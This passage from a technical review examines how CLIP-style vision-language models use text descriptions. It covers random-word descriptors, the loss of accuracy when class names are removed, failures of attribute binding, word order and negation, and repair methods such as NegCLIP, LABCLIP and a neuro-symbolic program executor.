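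They then dropped GPT-3 altogether. Their method, WaffleCLIP, completes the sentence with random words such as "foot loud" and random characters such as "jmhj, !J#m", thirty per class. The table gives average accuracy over the eight datasets for ViT-B/32, the larger ViT-L/14, and ResNet-50, which has a different architecture. The last row comes from a separate test in which they swapped whole lists of descriptors between classes.

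| Text added to the class name | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.34% | 67.34% | 52.51% |
| The class's own descriptors | 58.56% | 69.14% | 54.77% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% | 68.95% | 54.20% |
| Another class's descriptors | 55.03% | 65.69% | 51.72% |

Random text reproduces the whole gain on ViT-B/32, about 90% of it on ViT-L/14 and about 75% on ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 shortfall may come from mixing random characters with the random words, since random words alone scored 55.24% on that encoder, slightly more than the real descriptors.

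Roth and colleagues also scored each class by its best-matching descriptor instead of the average, reasoning that if CLIP were using the descriptors' meaning, the most suitable one should work well by itself. Over eleven datasets, accuracy fell from 56.05% to 54.74%, slightly below plain CLIP's 55.01%. This is weaker evidence than the substitution, because taking the maximum could lower accuracy even if every descriptor were informative. The highest of several noisy scores is often highest by chance, and a class with more descriptors has more chances of getting a high score this way.

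Random words have also done well in a related design that scores a picture against thousands of attributes. Yan (2023) found in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* that large numbers of attributes written by a language model performed almost the same as random words across eight datasets.

### Why text that says nothing can help

Since CLIP's scores shift with the wording, averaging over many texts reduces the effect of any one phrasing. Let u be the picture's vector and v_d the vector of the d-th text for a class, each scaled to length 1. Then

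$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}u\cdot v_d \;=\; u\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}v_d\Big)$$

so averaging n scores is the same as comparing the picture once with an averaged text vector. All the texts for a class contain its name, so the name's contribution survives in the average. The contributions of the other words vary from text to text and partly cancel out. If some phrase raises the scores of all classes equally, it has no effect on which class wins.

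Suppose a picture of a waffle scores an average of 0.30 for "waffle" and 0.29 for "pancake" over all possible wordings, but any single wording shifts each score at random, with a standard deviation of 0.02. With one wording, "waffle" scores higher about 64% of the time. Averaging thirty independent wordings cuts the standard deviation to about 0.004, and "waffle" then scores higher about 97% of the time. Real gains are much smaller because few pictures have scores this close and because different wordings tend to produce similar errors.

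But the variation has to come from the text. Roth and colleagues tried adding random noise to the vector for the ordinary prompt, thirty times per class. Small amounts of noise made no difference, and large amounts lowered accuracy. This makes sense because thirty random displacements around one vector average out to roughly the same vector, including any errors the original wording introduced. Running thirty new texts through the encoder instead puts the class name in thirty different contexts.

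Ordinary templates have a similar effect. Thirty handwritten ones, such as "A tattoo of a waffle", averaged 55.58% over the eleven datasets, compared with 56.31% for random text and 56.05% for GPT-3's descriptors.

### When the descriptors do matter

The content of descriptors affects CLIP's accuracy. If it didn't, giving each class another class's list would work as well as random text, but this lowers accuracy below plain CLIP on all three encoders. With ViT-B/32, swapping the lists lowered accuracy from 43.29% to 33.63% on satellite images and from 43.99% to 38.42% on textures, but barely changed it on bird species (52.47% to 52.52%) and pet breeds (86.54% to 86.28%).

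The satellite lists describe different scenes, such as industrial and residential areas. The bird lists all describe birds and differ in details such as plumage and bills, which a person would use to tell the species apart. Yet swapping the bird lists made no real difference on any of the three encoders. CLIP apparently responds to the general subject of a descriptor and hardly at all to the details that separate one bird from another. Roth and colleagues note that the lists often contain keywords tied to their class, which would explain why swapping them hurts performance on other datasets.

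They also found that adding real descriptors changed more of plain CLIP's predictions, for better and for worse, than adding random text did, even on datasets where random text was more accurate. Combining the two worked best. On ViT-L/14, adding GPT-3's descriptors to the random text raised average accuracy from 68.95% to 69.53%. This gain is small, since results varied by up to about half a point between random draws. On textures, real descriptors beat random text on every encoder, by 2.7 points on ViT-L/14. A texture usually fills the whole picture, so its description doesn't depend on finding one small part.

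Adding a single word for the broad category raised average accuracy more than adding descriptors did. Roth and colleagues asked GPT-3 what the classes in a dataset had in common and put the answer before the class name, as in "A photo of a food: a waffle". This raised plain CLIP's average on ViT-B/32 from 57.34% to 58.96%, although they could use it on only five of the eight datasets. The word can clarify an ambiguous name, such as "boxer", which is a dog among pets but could be an athlete elsewhere.

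They also swapped the category words between datasets to check whether their meaning mattered. On photos of food, accuracy was 84.66% with "food" and between 79.41% and 83.35% with the wrong words. But "food" also raised accuracy on satellite images from 40.78% to 47.81%, close to the 48.86% reached with the correct category, "land use". So the category word's meaning explains only part of its benefit.

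Descriptors seem most useful for names that were rare or absent in CLIP's training data. Menon and Vondrick tested the word game Wordle and the Ever Given, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, both of which became famous only after CLIP was trained. They wrote descriptors that made sense without the name, and mixed five pictures of each subject with 50,000 others. Searching with the descriptors ranked all five pictures of each in the top ten. Searching with the name alone found no Wordle pictures and one of the ship, which had its name painted on it.

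A larger test supports this. Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, applied Menon and Vondrick's method to 25 versions of CLIP, with GPT-4 writing the descriptors. Average accuracy rose from 41.8% to 48.3% on assistive objects such as Braille note-takers, which captions seldom mention, but fell from 58.9% to 57.0% on everyday objects. They did not try random text, but if averaging alone had produced the improvement, accuracy on everyday objects should have risen too.

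People can also change the classifier's decisions by editing its text. Menon and Vondrick found that both plain CLIP and their own classifier were biased towards Western weddings, and that GPT-3's descriptors put the groom in a tuxedo. They wrote four more sets of descriptors, with changes such as replacing "tuxedo" with "dashiki" or "kimono", and accuracy on photographs of weddings from other cultures rose sharply. The new words may not explain the whole gain, because the edited classifier labelled a picture a wedding if any of the five sets scored highest, which would give "wedding" more chances to win even if the descriptors were meaningless. Filling the four extra sets with random words would have measured that effect.

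### Taking the class name out

The prompt "waffle, which has a round shape" includes the class name, so CLIP can recognise the waffle from its name and treat the rest as variation in wording. All the information still reaches the classifier through text, but the description isn't a true bottleneck because it can be wrong or meaningless without changing the label. This setup also doesn't represent few-shot learning, where the concept may have no name. Removing the name is the obvious way to test whether CLIP uses the description.

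Baron, Tankel and colleagues (2024), in *Real Classification by Description*, did this for six datasets. A language model and then a text-matching program replaced each class name with a broad category, so that "Rhinoceros auklet" became "bird". They tried two styles of description, one made of full sentences and the other of short phrases about a single part or attribute, like Menon and Vondrick's. These are the results for ViT-L/14:

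| Dataset | Name only | Name and sentences | Sentences, no name | Short phrases, no name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 65.6% | 72.6% | 26.5% | 5.5% |
| Pet breeds | 87.9% | 93.8% | 49.0% | 17.1% |
| Car models | 72.1% | 74.3% | 12.1% | 7.6% |
| Bird species | 62.6% | 64.0% | 19.8% | 3.6% |
| Flowers | 72.3% | 74.0% | 24.4% | 5.6% |
| Food | 78.7% | 85.4% | 65.0% | 40.4% |

Guessing among the 200 bird species would give 0.5% accuracy, so the descriptions carry some information even without names. Accuracy drops least on food, perhaps because the food descriptions list ingredients, which CLIP can recognise by name.

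A stronger encoder improved recognition by name much more than recognition by description. Going from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14 raised accuracy on car models from 54.2% to 72.1% with names, but only from 9.4% to 12.1% with sentences that omitted the name. A fourth encoder, ConvNeXt, reached 79.9% with names and 12.0% without them.

Other studies found similar losses. In *Investigating the Role of Attribute Context in Vision-Language Models for Object Recognition* (2023), removing class names lowered accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer set of test photographs, by up to 40.5 points, while removing or changing the adjectives in Menon and Vondrick's descriptors had no significant effect. *Visual-Semantic Decomposition and Partial Alignment for Document-based Zero-Shot Learning* (2024) used encyclopedia articles, which are longer than descriptors, and CLIP's accuracy still fell considerably when a word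 such as "bird" replaced the class name.

But these losses in accuracy may come from the descriptions rather than from CLIP, since a phrase such as "black wings" can fit thirty species. None of these studies measured how well people do with the same descriptions when class names are removed, so they don't show whether CLIP's scores match people's judgments.

*Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (Gare, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a bad description. Language models describe strawberries as red, but in a collection of sketches every strawberry is a colourless line drawing. An interpreter that gave those drawings a low score for "red" would be reading the word correctly.

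To measure how much the choice of descriptors matters, they started with Menon and Vondrick's descriptors. With CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder, these gave 59.5% accuracy on ImageNet with class names and 15.5% without. They then used labelled training pictures to choose five descriptors per class from the same pool, keeping those whose CLIP scores were most closely associated with the class. Accuracy without names rose to 19.4%. A larger pool of attributes raised it to 23.8%. With that larger pool, sixteen training pictures per class and no limit on the number of descriptors, it reached 45.5%.

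So better descriptors recover a good part of the loss. But Gare and colleagues chose them by how CLIP responds to them, and people might not associate them with the same classes. A long weighted list could work as a code that only CLIP can use. The section on searching for descriptions covers that risk.

Asking about a single attribute is the cleanest way to separate the describer's errors from the interpreter's. Baron and colleagues gave CLIP six texts about a bird that differed only in one attribute, such as the colour in "a bird with red wings". Only one text was right, so guessing would score about 17%. CLIP averaged 33%, scoring 38% on colour, 38% on size and 23% on shape. On head shape it scored 2%, well below chance, so it must have consistently favoured wrong answers.

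GPT-4 wrote the answers counted as correct from the species name, without seeing the pictures, so some were probably wrong. But GPT-4-vision, a generative multimodal model, scored between 72% and 81% on the three kinds of attribute. It may have scored higher because it associates the same attributes with each species as GPT-4 does. Even so, most of the answers were probably visible in the pictures, and CLIP missed them. Extra training on descriptions without names raised CLIP's scores to 46% for colour, 45% for size and 33% for shape, so its original training is at least partly responsible for its low scores.

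### Labels count for more than details

In *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees*, Xue, Han and colleagues (2025) measured how much CLIP's similarity score falls when the label or the descriptor is wrong. Averaged over six datasets, replacing the correct label with a wrong one lowered the score by 5.91 on a hundred-point scale, while keeping the label and adding a descriptor from another class lowered it by only 0.23. If CLIP converts these differences into probabilities with its maximum multiplier of 100, the right label gets a probability of about 99.7% against a single wrong label, and the right descriptor gets only about 56% against a wrong descriptor.

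| Dataset | Drop for a wrong label | Drop for a wrong descriptor |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Caltech) | 9.04 | 0.79 |
| Textures | 3.40 | 0.52 |
| Pet breeds | 10.18 | 0.09 |
| Satellite images | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Aircraft | 4.16 | 0.02 |
| Flowers | 7.69 | −0.10 |

On flowers, the mismatched descriptors scored slightly higher. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the imbalance, since a descriptor taken from another class may still be true. A phrase written for one dog breed will often fit another, so even a model that interpreted descriptors perfectly would show only a small drop on pets. On the Caltech set, where the classes have less in common, a wrong descriptor mattered more, though still less than a tenth as much as a wrong label.

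Xue and colleagues also compared accuracy across three datasets and three versions of CLIP. Accuracy averaged 78.24% with labels alone and 24.31% with descriptors alone. When they combined the two and required CLIP to pick a text in which both the label and the descriptor were right, accuracy was 2.28%. This last test is harsh because, as before, a picture may fit several descriptors but only some count as correct.

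A person who reads "waffle, which has a round shape" will also mostly look for a waffle, so relying on the label doesn't by itself show that CLIP misunderstands the description. But a person would notice that "a bird with blue wheels" is a false description of an ordinary bird, while CLIP's score may barely change. CLIP also has trouble with word order and with matching attributes to the right objects, which the next section covers.

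Part of the difficulty seems to be that many details occupy only a small part of the picture. Xue and colleagues found that CLIP responds better to local descriptions when it is given random crops of a picture, in which a beak or a tail can fill most of the frame. CLIP can therefore recognise some details that barely affect its score for the whole picture.

It is still largely unknown whether newer encoders do better. Gare and colleagues published their results in July 2026, but they tested a version of CLIP from 2021. Massiceti and colleagues made the widest comparison, covering 25 CLIP models, including much larger encoders and training sets of up to 3.8 billion pairs. However, they looked only at the difference between words for colour and words for material.

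Three annotators labelled the colour and material of 208 objects that blind and low-vision people had filmed with their phones. The researchers then combined each label with the object's name to make texts such as "yellow mug" and "plastic cup". CLIP classified the objects 7.1 points more accurately with the colour texts than with the material texts. Blind people often describe things by how they feel to the touch, so this difference could make an assistive app work less well for them.

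Some of the difference may come from the choice of test objects. If most of them are plastic, "plastic" will not help any reader choose between them. But the similarity scores suggest that CLIP also has trouble with the material words themselves. The object's name alone had an average similarity of 24.07 to the picture. Adding the correct colour raised this to 25.20, while adding the correct material lowered it to 23.88. Massiceti and colleagues found that colour words appeared about four times as often as material words in the captions of three large public training sets, so CLIP models trained on such captions have had far fewer chances to learn what "plastic" looks like.

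## How CLIP reads word order, attribute binding and negation

CLIP can recognise every word in a description and still misapply the description, because its meaning also depends on how the words are combined. "A red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" contain the same words but describe different scenes. Telling them apart requires binding, or attaching each attribute to the right object. A system that responds to which words a text contains but not to their order behaves like a bag of words.

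### What a sum of words keeps

The simplest bag of words gives each word a fixed vector e and adds the vectors up:

$$v(\text{red cube, blue sphere})=e(\text{red})+e(\text{cube})+e(\text{blue})+e(\text{sphere})=v(\text{blue cube, red sphere})$$

Both descriptions get the same vector, so they have the same similarity to every image. A classifier that must choose between them can only guess, and it will be right half the time.

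| Description | What a sum of word vectors does with it |
|---|---|
| "striped" | keeps its meaning |
| "a blue shape near a yellow triangle" | scores it the same as "a yellow shape near a blue triangle" |
| "a cube to the left of a sphere" | scores it the same as "a sphere to the left of a cube" |
| "a street with no cars" | gives a higher score to streets with cars |
| "only red cubes" | has no way to penalise everything that isn't a red cube |

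In the fourth row, "no" adds its own term to the score but can't reverse the sign of the term for "cars". A street with cars will therefore normally score higher than a similar street without them. The vector for "only" might favour pictures with few objects, but it can't make the score depend on whether those objects are red cubes.

CLIP's text encoder is more capable than this. It is a transformer, a network that processes words together with their positions, and it gives the two descriptions of the cube and sphere different vectors. It is unclear whether this difference raises the score of the correct description.

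### Swapped captions

In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) introduced ARO, a large test of how these models handle attribution, relation and order. They took photographs already labelled with objects, attributes and relations, and cropped each photograph to show two prominent objects. For each crop, the model chooses between a true caption, such as "the horse is eating the grass", and the same caption with the objects or attributes swapped. There are 23,937 cases for relations and 28,748 for attributes, and guessing scores 50%.

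CLIP chose the right caption in 62% of the attribute cases. It averaged about 60% on relations but scored 49% on "to the left of" and "to the right of", which make up nearly two thirds of the relation cases. Two other models, BLIP and X-VLM, scored 88% and 87% on the attribute cases, so those cases can be solved.

In another test, CLIP chooses between the true caption and four scrambled versions, such as "green ball with a remarkable chair behind a blue scene". Guessing would score 20%, and CLIP scored 46% on one set of photographs and 59% on another. Word order therefore affects CLIP's scores, so "bag of words" is only an approximation. It is most accurate when both captions are good English and differ only in which words go together.

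Winoground, a hand-made set of 400 cases that Thrush and colleagues published in 2022, is harder to pass by luck. Each case has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. A model gets credit on the strictest measure, the group score, only if it matches each image to the right caption and each caption to the right image. Both correct pairings must therefore score higher than both incorrect ones, which happens by chance one time in six. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that models performed around chance on Winoground's matching tasks. They also cite Diwan and colleagues' criticism that many cases require common sense or involve unusual pictures, so a model can fail them for reasons other than word order.

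A model can easily score below 17% on such a measure without being biased towards wrong answers. If it ignores binding but scores one caption's phrasing slightly higher for any image, it picks that caption for both images and is right about one. It then gets a group score of zero despite 50% accuracy on single choices.

### Why contrastive training hardly teaches word order

For each image i in a batch, CLIP's training reduces the loss

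$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(\tau s_{ii})}{\sum_j \exp(\tau s_{ij})}$$

where s_ij is the similarity between image i and caption j, and τ is the learned multiplier. Suppose the right caption is "a black dog and a white cat" and the other 32,767 captions are about harbours, kitchens and birthday cakes. The words "dog" and "cat" are enough to find it, and the loss can fall almost to zero without any use of word order.

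Ignoring word order raises the loss only when a batch contains both "a black dog and a white cat" and "a white dog and a black cat". The model can then give the correct caption a probability of at most one half, for a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69. If one caption in 10,000 appeared in a batch with its swapped version, learning to use word order would lower the average loss by only about 0.00007.

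Yuksekgonul and colleagues supported this argument by shuffling all the words in every caption of a standard retrieval test. Choosing among the captions for 5,000 images, CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 50.3% of images with normal word order and 34.1% with shuffled words. They describe losses like these as marginal, but CLIP lost about a third of its correct answers. Still, 34.1% is far above chance with thousands of candidates, so most of the information CLIP uses for retrieval is in the words themselves rather than their order.

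To fix this, they continued CLIP's training on captioned photographs and added the missing comparisons to the batch: a version of each caption with words or phrases swapped, and images very similar to the originals. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 81% on ARO's relation tests and 71% on its attribute tests.

### Passing the test without looking at the picture

The scores for individual relations cast doubt on what NegCLIP learned.

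| Relation | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| wearing | 47% | 99% |
| holding | 58% | 97% |
| riding | 71% | 98% |
| to the left of | 49% | 50% |
| behind | 56% | 29% |
| under | 64% | 43% |

Swapping the nouns around "wearing", "holding" or "riding" usually produces nonsense, such as "the shirt is wearing the man", which a model can reject without using the image. With "to the left of", "behind" and "under", both captions are often plausible, and NegCLIP did no better than CLIP or did worse. One exception is "in front of", where accuracy rose from 54% with CLIP to 75% with NegCLIP. But a bias towards captions that begin with, for example, the person would raise accuracy on "in front of" and lower it on "behind", and accuracy on "behind" did fall.

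In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave existing tests to two models that see only text, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that rates how grammatical it is. By always choosing the caption they rated higher, these models outscored the best of 17 versions of CLIP on nine of ten tasks. Some of the false captions were awkwardly worded, such as "olives and grapes inside a plate".

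Hsieh and colleagues built SugarCrepe as a replacement. ChatGPT wrote fluent, sensible false captions, and people removed any that were true of the picture. Hsieh and colleagues then measured how much higher each text-only model scored the true caption than the false one. They discarded cases until gaps in favour of the true caption were exactly as common as gaps of the same size in favour of the false one. The text-only models' accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance.

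On these captions, the version of CLIP used for NegCLIP scored 61% when two objects were swapped and 64% when two attributes were. People scored 99% and 100%. None of the 17 versions exceeded 75% on either kind of swap, even with many times more parameters or training data. Training against swaps also helped less on SugarCrepe. On old-style swapped captions, accuracy was 69% after ordinary extra training and 94% after training against swaps on the same photographs. On SugarCrepe's swaps, the scores were 71% and 76%.

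SugarCrepe is also flawed, because in 2,754 of its 7,512 cases the false caption adds an object or attribute to the true one, which usually makes it longer. *BindCLIP* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only 35 of these pairs with captions of equal length, so a model that prefers the shorter caption gets a high score on them. The total SugarCrepe score can therefore rise without any improvement in binding, and the scores on swaps are a better measure of it.

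### Binding inside each encoder

CLIP chooses between captions by comparing the image's vector with each caption's vector. When it chooses wrongly, the vectors may not record which colour belongs to which shape, or both may record it in forms that the comparison doesn't connect. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but not Uni-Modally*, separated these explanations by testing each encoder on its own.

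The study trained a linear probe for each kind of object. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property from a weighted sum of the numbers in a frozen vector. Given CLIP's vector for a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, the cube probe should output "red" and the sphere probe "blue". Other probes did the same with the vectors for captions. The test scenes used combinations absent from training, so the probes couldn't succeed by memorising them.

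| Scenes | Choosing between swapped captions | Probes on image vectors | Probes on text vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple coloured shapes (CLEVR) | 56% | 96% | 100% |
| Animals (PUG:SPAR) | 51% | 99% | 99% |
| Animals, attributes independent of position (PUG:SPARE) | 50% | 95% | 100% |

The last set exists because PUG:SPAR always puts certain attributes on the left and others on the right, which a probe could exploit.

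Koishigarina and colleagues compare the CLEVR results with 12%, the score for guessing among eight colours. That baseline is too low, because a probe could be right about half the time using a vector that recorded only "red" and "blue", with no link to the shapes. Their control experiment provides a better baseline. They trained new encoders to detect which attributes were present without linking them to objects, and probes on those encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text. Compared with these scores, the evidence for binding in CLIP's image vectors is strong, but the evidence for its text vectors is weaker than 100% against 12% suggests.

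A search task gives further evidence that CLIP's image vectors encode which colour belongs to which shape. Each picture contains many green spheres and red cubes, and half also contain one red sphere. The red sphere adds no new colour or shape, so a list of what is in the picture would barely change. A linear classifier on the image vectors detected it with over 80% accuracy among up to 35 objects, while comparing the pictures with captions did no better than guessing. But when Koishigarina and colleagues increased the number of objects in the colour test, the image probes' accuracy fell to around 60%, while the text probes stayed above 80%.

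A small model shows how both vectors can contain the binding while their similarity ignores it. Let b be +1 for a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, and −1 for the swapped scene. Let b′ be +1 or −1 for the two captions in the same way. Suppose the image encoder records binding along a direction p and the text encoder along a direction q:

$$u=c+b\,p,\qquad v=d+b'q$$

$$u\cdot v=c\cdot d+b\,(p\cdot d)+b'(c\cdot q)+b\,b'(p\cdot q)$$

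The vectors c and d hold everything else about the scene and the caption. Only the last term depends on whether picture and caption match, and it is zero if p and q are at right angles. A probe can still read b from u because it learns the direction p from examples, whereas the dot product multiplies the image and caption vectors as they are. The term b′(c · q) remains and favours the same caption for both pictures, which would produce the very low group scores described above.

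If this is the fault, re-aligning the directions should fix it. Koishigarina and colleagues multiply every text vector by a matrix A before comparing it with the image:

$$s(x,w)=u(x)\cdot A\,v(w)$$

The method, called LABCLIP, trains the matrix A, starting from the identity matrix. Like NegCLIP, it trains on true and swapped captions, but it keeps both encoders frozen. It raised accuracy in choosing between the true and swapped captions from 58% to 95% on CLEVR, from 53% to 97% on PUG:SPAR and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE. (CLIP's starting figures differ slightly from those in the table because they come from a separate evaluation.) The matrix has about 590,000 parameters, compared with 428 million in the full model. On CLEVR, re-alignment also raised the cosine similarity between the weights of the image probes and those of the text probes from 0.20 to 0.75, as the explanation predicts.

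The gains were smaller on photographs. With the matrix A trained on captioned photographs, accuracy on SugarCrepe's swaps rose from 62% to 74%, close to NegCLIP's 75%. Accuracy on ARO's relations rose from 63% to 82%, but some of that gain may again come from plausibility, since training A can also raise the score of sensible wording for every image. This wouldn't help with the synthetic scenes, where a red cube is as plausible as a blue one, so they are cleaner evidence. LABCLIP also made CLIP slightly worse at classifying pictures of single objects.

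### Comparing phrases with parts of the picture

Koishigarina and colleagues trained and tested each synthetic repair on the same kind of scene. In *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026) tested performance on unfamiliar scenes and included two newer encoder families, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder. Their test, BiSCoR-Ctrl, has 1,000 cases each for colour, size, material and quantity. As in Winoground, each case has two images and two captions, but the images are computer-generated and differ only in the swapped property.

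They also tried a different way of comparing the text with the image. The program cuts the image into many overlapping crops x_i and splits the caption into phrases w_j, such as "black cat" and "white dog", while also keeping the whole caption as one of the phrases. It finds the best crop for each phrase and averages the similarities:

$$S(x,w)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\max_i\, s(x_i,w_j)$$

This changes the task into one that even a bag-of-words model can do. A crop of the black cat alone matches "black cat" well, but no crop of a single animal matches "white cat", so the swapped caption scores lower. The encoders stay frozen. The table gives group scores, for which chance is about 17%.

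| Encoder | Whole image against whole caption | Best crop for each phrase |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.4% | 24.9% |
| Perception Encoder, small | 8.5% | 44.7% |
| Perception Encoder, large | 3.8% | 52.9% |
| SigLIP 2, small | 4.5% | 47.6% |
| SigLIP 2, large | 4.8% | 56.4% |

With ordinary scoring, the newer encoders fail almost as completely as the 2021 CLIP, and larger versions do no better. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) had already reported gains from matching image crops with phrases, and found that the crops were essential.

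Scores vary widely around these averages, depending on the property. For colour, the crop method scored between 77% and 97%, depending on the encoder, but it never exceeded 18% for size or 20% for quantity. Size scores are probably low because a crop removes whatever the object would be compared with. The method also ignores where the crops lie, so it helps little with phrases like "a cube to the left of a sphere". A fixed rule outside CLIP splits the caption and so decides which adjective goes with which noun, which makes the method a modest version of the program executors covered in the next section.

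Miranda and colleagues then tried to learn the matching from photographs instead of imposing it. They added a small transformer that receives the separate vectors for image patches and for words, before each encoder merges its own into one. This raised CLIP's score on BiSCoR-Ctrl from 1.4% to 15.1% and the small Perception Encoder's from 8.5% to 30.0%. The same transformer brought no gain when it received only one vector for the image and one for the text. Retraining the encoders didn't help much. NegCLIP scored 1.8%, and four other models trained to improve such matching scored between 1.2% and 1.7%.

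This seems to contradict Koishigarina and colleagues, who recovered binding from single vectors with only a matrix. But they trained their CLEVR matrix on CLEVR scenes, while Miranda and colleagues trained their transformer on photographs and then tested it on CLEVR-style scenes. Most likely, the single vectors do contain the binding, but the directions that encode it differ between kinds of picture, so a repair learned on one kind doesn't work well on another. However, one repair is a matrix and the other a transformer, and nobody has yet settled the question by training a matrix on photographs and testing it on BiSCoR-Ctrl.

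Song and colleagues' BindCLIP also matches words with patches from a frozen CLIP, but gives each patch a limited capacity. If "red" and "cube" use up a region, less of it remains for "blue", which prevents both captions from claiming the same evidence. The gains are modest:

| Test | CLIP | BindCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ARO, relations | 53.8% | 57.2% |
| ARO, attributes | 61.6% | 63.5% |
| SugarCrepe, swapped attributes | 62.3% | 65.5% |
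| What'sUp, both arrangements right | 4 of 410 | 17 of 410 |

The improvement on swapped attributes is within the margin of error. What'sUp pairs pictures of the same objects in different arrangements, such as a mug on a table and a mug under it, and a pair counts as correct only if the model gets both pictures right. The number of correct pairs rises from 4 to 17, which is a real improvement, but the model still gets 393 pairs wrong.

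To test whether the matching itself was responsible, Song and colleagues replaced it with one that gave every word the same distribution over patches. Accuracy dropped by 5 to 14 points on their own tests of spatial relations, but by less than 3 on replaced words, swapped roles and negation. On ARO, scores fell slightly for relations and rose slightly for attributes. So the matching seems to help mainly with where things are, which the crop method leaves out.

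### Pictures with something missing

A negated description fits an image only if the image lacks what the text names. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, tested how models handle negation with 79,000 examples. In one task, a model chooses among four descriptions of an image that differ in what they affirm and deny. Most CLIP-type models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the best result was 39%.

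On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct answer stated what was present, but 3% of the time when it stated only what was absent. The second figure is far below both the average and what random guessing would score, and reading captions as bags of words explains why. Suppose the picture shows a dog and no cat. "This image does not include a cat" is true, but "this image does not include a dog" mentions the dog, so a model that ignores "not" will choose the false statement almost every time. Alhamoud and colleagues found that most models made this mistake.

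Larger versions of CLIP did no better, and neither did the more recent SigLIP and AIMV2. Two medical models lost 16 and 33 points on chest X-rays when they had to choose whether an image showed a condition, rather than which condition it showed. Negation hurt image search less, because a negated query still describes what should be in the image. When "there is no" and an absent object were added to ordinary captions, CLIP ranked the right photograph in the top five in 48.0% of searches, down from 54.8%.

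To find the cause, Alhamoud and colleagues plotted the text vectors for many phrasings that affirm or deny the presence of the same objects. CLIP's vectors for affirmations and denials overlapped, whereas a text-only model separated them clearly. ConCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on negated captions, also separated them, but it placed "no dog" and "no cat" in nearly the same spot. The plots show only the directions in which the vectors vary most, so CLIP's vectors might still encode negation along a direction in which they vary less. A linear probe like Koishigarina and colleagues' could test this.

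CLIP's training captions rarely mention what a picture lacks, so Alhamoud and colleagues generated about 30 million that do and continued CLIP's training on them. Accuracy on the four-way choice rose from 39% to 47%. It reached 54% when they added training on four-way choices of the same kind, though ordinary search then got worse. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) still calls negation unresolved in models of this type. Generative multimodal models also have trouble with negation. In *NegVQA* (2025), Zhang, Su and colleagues found that 20 vision-language models did much worse on negated questions than on the originals.

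### Relational descriptions as rules

A text-bottleneck classifier that uses CLIP might give "a blue shape near a yellow triangle" as its rule for a concept. A person would read this as excluding a yellow shape near a blue triangle. CLIP will probably score the two scenes similarly, leading the classifier to accept both. Its accuracy will still be high if such scenes are rare in the test set. Accuracy also stayed high when Roth and colleagues filled the descriptions with random words.

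The printed rule may even have the colours swapped. If the describer proposes both versions, they will score nearly the same on the examples, and the program will choose between them based on small differences that have little to do with the pictures. A person who notices the error and swaps the colours back may find that almost no labels change. Adding "with no cars" to a description of a street may bring in more pictures with cars, because the description now mentions them.

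Descriptions such as "striped" or "made of wood" are safer in this respect, although CLIP can still misread the individual word. To check a relation, a researcher can collect pictures that fit only the description and pictures that fit only its swapped version, then label all of them using each description in turn. An interpreter that applies the relation as a person would will change every label when the description is swapped. If most labels stay the same, the relation in the printed description isn't part of the rule the classifier follows.

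## A program executor over learned perception: the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner

CLIP compares a whole picture with a whole description, so swapping the colours in "a red cube and a blue sphere" hardly changes its score. A program executor applies the description to one object at a time and combines its words by explicit rules. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019) built such an executor to answer questions about pictures. Answering "Is there a red cube?" means deciding whether the description "there is a red cube" fits the picture, so the system can also serve as an interpreter f(x, w).

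### From a sentence to a score

A pretrained detector first draws a box around each object. A second network turns each box into a vector and adds features of the whole picture, because the meaning of a word such as "large" depends on the other objects in the picture.

A parser then translates the sentence into a program built from a short list of operations. "There is a red cube" becomes Exist(Filter(cube, Filter(red, Scene))), which runs from the inside out. It takes all the objects in the scene, keeps the red ones, then keeps only the cubes, and checks whether any are left.

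To decide what counts as red, the system compares each object with a learned vector for "red":

$$P(o\text{ is red})=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\cos\big(\text{ColourOf}(o),\,v_{\text{red}}\big)-\gamma}{\tau}\right)$$

ColourOf is a small network that extracts colour information from the object's vector. Shape and the other attributes each have their own such network. The constants γ and τ shift and scale the similarity before σ turns it into a probability.

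Finally, the executor runs the program on these probabilities. An object is never simply in or out of a set, but belongs to it with a score between 0 and 1. Suppose a picture contains three objects:

| Object | P(red) | P(cube) | Smaller of the two | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.855 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| **"Exists" (the largest score)** | | | **0.9** | **0.855** |

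The 2019 system takes the smaller of the two probabilities, so its answer is 0.9. *Grammar-Based Grounded Lexicon Learning* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2022) reuses the executor but describes filtering as multiplication.

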